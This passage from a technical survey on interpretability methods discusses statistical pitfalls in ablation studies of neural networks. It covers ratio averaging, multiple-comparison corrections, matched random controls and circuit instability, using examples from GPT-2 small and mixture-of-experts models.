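Researchers can also test whether a part matters by training a new model without it. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found that this can give a very different result from ablation. Tian studied convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence, such as a genome. Some blocks in these networks let each output draw on a wider span of positions. On simulated genomes, removing those blocks from a trained network did 8.3 times as much damage as training a network without them. On real genomes, it did 16.1 times as much.

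The difference came from the normalisation layers inside the blocks. They calculated averages over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of all the others. Ablation removed some of these layers along with the blocks, while a network trained without the blocks could get the summary through its remaining normalisation layers. On an artificial task where labels rarely changed along the sequence, a network whose convolutions reached only 9 positions had an accuracy of 0.967. The best possible accuracy was 0.976 using all 4,096 positions and about 0.548 using only 9.

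Testing inputs one at a time would miss this route. In Tian's network, changing one distant position affects an output about 0.00003 times as much as changing the output's own position. But the distant effects add up to a total as large as the direct effect, with the opposite sign.

Transformers normalise each token separately, so by Tian's criterion they lack this route and the factors of 8.3 and 16.1 don't apply. When Tian's networks normalised each position separately, ablation and retraining nearly agreed. Even so, ablation measures what a trained model loses when a part is removed, while retraining measures how well a model can learn to do without it. A retrained model may use a new mechanism, so its success doesn't show that the original contained a backup.

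### Ratios and averages

Researchers often report self-repair as a share of the direct effect lost, but this share becomes unstable when the direct effect is small. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.50 on one token and later parts restore 0.30, while on another token the direct effect is 0.01 and they restore 0.05, the shares are 60% and 500%, which average 280%. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect instead gives 0.35 / 0.51, or 69%.

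The order of averaging and dividing also affects the best-known faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, and reported that the IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they divided for each prompt and then averaged. On a few prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, as happens when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Even among the middle half of prompts, the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

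Averaging before dividing avoids these extreme ratios, but it gives more weight to prompts with large leads. Reporting the effects in logits first is safest. Gong and colleagues ranked by growth rather than by a ratio, partly to avoid dividing by small numbers. Ratios can still be useful for ordering heads, even when the size of the ratios would be misleading.

An average can also hide opposite results. If two heads have an interaction of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the mean is zero, even though the heads interact on every prompt. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of variation in self-repair, which on some tokens restored more than the removed head had contributed.

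#### Seven experts out of eight

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) provide an example of a misleading average in *From Observation to Intervention*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In OLMoE, one of these models, each of the 16 layers has 64 experts and uses eight per token. At 500 token positions, they removed between one and seven of the active experts in a single layer, starting with those the model weighted most heavily.

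In the last layer, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by 0.431 on average, but the median rise was below 0.02, so the removal made almost no difference for at least half the tokens. At the 95th percentile, the loss rose by 2.633, which cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 14. Reporting only the median would make the experts look dispensable, while reporting only the mean would suggest moderate damage across all tokens. In the other layers tested, the mean rise was at most 0.083, but the 95th percentile reached 0.709 in one of them.

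Engmann and colleagues describe the early and middle layers as redundant. Their experiment doesn't establish that the experts there can replace one another, because the whole layer may contribute little on most tokens. The averages for the last layer also show no clear sign of substitution. Removing the first expert had an effect of 0.082, and each further removal added between 0.028 and 0.076. If the experts had been compensating for one another, the later removals should have had larger effects than the first, although removing the most heavily weighted experts first would tend to make the later effects smaller. A better test would measure the effect of removing each expert alone at the same positions, and examine the tokens in the upper tail separately.

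### Choosing the parts after seeing their scores

Testing enough pairs of heads will produce apparent interactions even in a model that has none. If every true interaction among the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1 logits, about 515 pairs would pass a 5% significance test, and the largest estimate would probably be close to 0.4. A researcher who reported that pair with its estimate from the same prompts used to select it would be reporting noise as an interaction.

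Studies of redundancy are prone to a version of this mistake because researchers look for parts that seem unimportant alone. Suppose each of 144 heads has a true effect of 0.10, measured with a standard error of 0.05, and the effects simply add up. The four lowest measured effects would sum to nearly zero, because the researcher has selected the measurements with the most downward error. Removing those four heads together would have an effect of 0.40. The apparent redundancy would disappear if the researcher chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured both the single and the joint effects on another.

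Selecting tokens can also change the result. Rushing and Nanda focus on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest. This suits a study of the head's main function, but they point out that it exaggerates the contribution of normalisation. An average over these tokens doesn't describe how the head behaves on ordinary text.

#### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For all pairs in GPT-2 small, 0.05 becomes about 0.000005. This limits the chance of even one false finding, but it also rejects many real but weak interactions. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. This suits a search whose results the researcher will test again. Ahmad and colleagues set this rate at 5% for a list of components they had fixed before the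 experiment.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies false discovery control to dictionary features using knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate how the features vary together but carry no extra information about the task. If the copies score as well as the real features, high scores mean little. The paper reports 129 features under a 10% limit and states that at most 10% of them are false, but the limit applies to the average proportion of false features over repeated experiments and depends on how well the copies imitate the features. The method also tests whether a feature is related to the task's labels, not whether removing it would change the model's output.

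Engmann and colleagues show that a strict statistical rule is useful but hard to apply evenly. They asked whether routine statistics, such as how often a model uses an expert, predict which expert matters most for a token. They tested four statistics in five layers of each of three models. None of the 60 combinations met the corrected threshold on both of the required significance tests. The best had a standardised effect of 0.222 and passed one test, but failed the other with a p-value of 0.036.

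They then ran a control to show that the experiment could detect a real effect. The control used the weight the model gives an expert on each token, and found an effect of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE. But this result also passed only one of the two tests at its corrected threshold of 0.01; its p-value on the other was 0.019. The control would have failed if the two-test rule had applied to it too.

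Six of the 60 combinations had p-values below 0.05 before correction, compared with about three expected by chance, and all six effects were positive. The tests are not fully independent, so this is only weak evidence that the statistics have some predictive value. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are too wide to show that the effects are zero. Similarly, when a test finds no interaction between two heads, its interval may be too wide to show that the interaction is zero.

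### What a random set has to match

Removing any eight heads may do damage, so researchers compare the damage from a joint removal with the damage from removing random sets. But heads drawn from the whole model may be in earlier layers or contribute less to begin with, and either difference could explain the result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain their own answers, draws random sets that match the chosen components in number, layer and kind. It also uses a separate part of the data to check that the effect is large enough, relative to its spread, for the test to be informative.

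Matching on damage matters most when the claim is about backups. If removing the name movers activates other heads, any equally harmful removal could have the same effect. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by removing the 16 matched sets, which did not reveal the backups. They had chosen these sets from 5,000 random ones, using separate prompts, and matched them on depth, damage and the overall change in the output.

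Without matching, the comparison can even show a difference in the wrong direction. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread. Two circuits found under different settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes, which suggests that the real searches were less consistent than chance.

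The disagreement among random circuits was low because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement was 27% for the discovered circuits and 42% for the random ones, so the discovered circuits were more consistent than chance after all. In a study of joint ablation, the number of parts removed could distort a pooled comparison in the same way.

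### When the circuit changes with the settings

A joint ablation usually starts from a list of parts found by an earlier search. If small decisions change that list, they may also change the conclusion about redundancy. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score fell when they used resample instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, when they averaged the replacement values over more prompts, and when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the circuit's definition, gave a median score well over 100%.

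In Mahale's study, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The two most common conclusions contradicted each other. The behaviour was attributed mainly to early layers in 41% of the circuits, and to late layers and a small number of parts in 28%. The choice of score contributed most to the disagreement, but using the same score throughout reduced it only from 73% to 59%.

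Redundancy could explain some of the low overlap between circuits. If either of two branches is enough for the task, a search may find a different one each time. But then the circuits should behave alike, and Mahale found that they got the same prompts right no more often than chance would predict. Many of the circuits were also poor. A third had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% and rose with size. The low overlap is therefore good evidence that the searches are unreliable, but weak evidence that GPT-2 small contains many complete alternatives.

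Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced part of the instability to the prompts. When they measured the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. They then repeated a gradient-based search on 100 datasets made by resampling the original prompts. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap between two of the resulting circuits (the number of connections they shared divided by the number in either) was 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases. It is surprising that resampling gave the lowest overlap, since new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones, so a single overlap figure isn't a full measure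 of uncertainty.

Some of the circuits were also too small and inaccurate for their overlap to mean much. For the IOI task in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, changing the settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, each of which disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This threshold is a useful warning, but a redundant model could fall below it because different resamples may find different circuits that do the same job. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, which could reflect several distinct circuits or just a few borderline connections. Removing the parts that differ between the clusters, first separately and then together, would help show whether they substitute for one another.

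A circuit search can also give stable results that are incomplete. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a search returns the same circuit when the dataset changes by a limited amount. A search that leaves out the same backup every time could meet that guarantee.

### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

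- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should not depend on the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it. This test uses the Bonferroni correction.

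Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier sequences in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit and the circuit for predicting the year a war ended failed all three.

The minimality test removes connections one at a time, so connections it flags as unnecessary may still be useful. In the either-or model, it would flag both branches. Shi and colleagues also removed connections cumulatively, starting with the least important, and found that about 20% of the IOI circuit could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. This rules out the simple case in which the removed connections cover only for one another, but they could still be backups for the connections that remain.

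Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence when there are few prompts, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a difference or a dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real problem.

They also found that the result could depend on which random circuits they used for comparison. Removing a circuit for completing Python documentation did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model, but not more than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model. On the IOI and year tasks, replacing values throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found for the IOI heads. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit can't measure its quality without a stated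 baseline.

### More prompts do not mean more models

Testing an interaction on 10,000 prompts instead of 100 gives a more precise average for the model under study, but it does not show whether another model with the same design would have the interaction. In Ye's ten sorting models, which differed only in their random seeds, the damage from joint removal ranged from 10 to 73 points. Treating each model as one observation gives an average of 43.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 60.

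The word "seed" can be confusing here because Ye used different seeds to train separate models, while Mahale used them to select prompts for a single trained model. Mahale found that holding the seed fixed barely changed the disagreement between circuits, but this shows only that the choice of prompts mattered little in that study.

Another mistake is to treat observations that share a source as independent. Ten heads form 45 pairs, but each head appears in nine of them, so one unusual head can affect nine results. Mahale faced the same problem with pairs of circuits, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the settings that produced the circuits instead of the pairs. For a joint ablation, a researcher can calculate the interaction on each prompt, then resample whole prompts. Calculating it on each prompt shows whether the interaction changes sign between prompts, and resampling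 whole prompts keeps the single and joint effects from the same prompt together.

### What a joint ablation study should report

- The scale, the score before any removal, and the lowest score the model could reach.
- Every single effect, their sum and the joint effect, in the same units.
- The replacement values and token positions, with results for a second kind of replacement and with the final normalisation held fixed.
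- How the researchers chose the parts, how many sets they tried, and which prompts they kept for the final measurement.
- Random sets matched for size, kind of component, depth and damage.
- The median and the tails of the interaction across prompts, as well as its mean.
- The rule for significance, fixed in advance and applied to the controls too.
- Separate uncertainty for prompts and for trained models, or a statement that the result concerns only one model.
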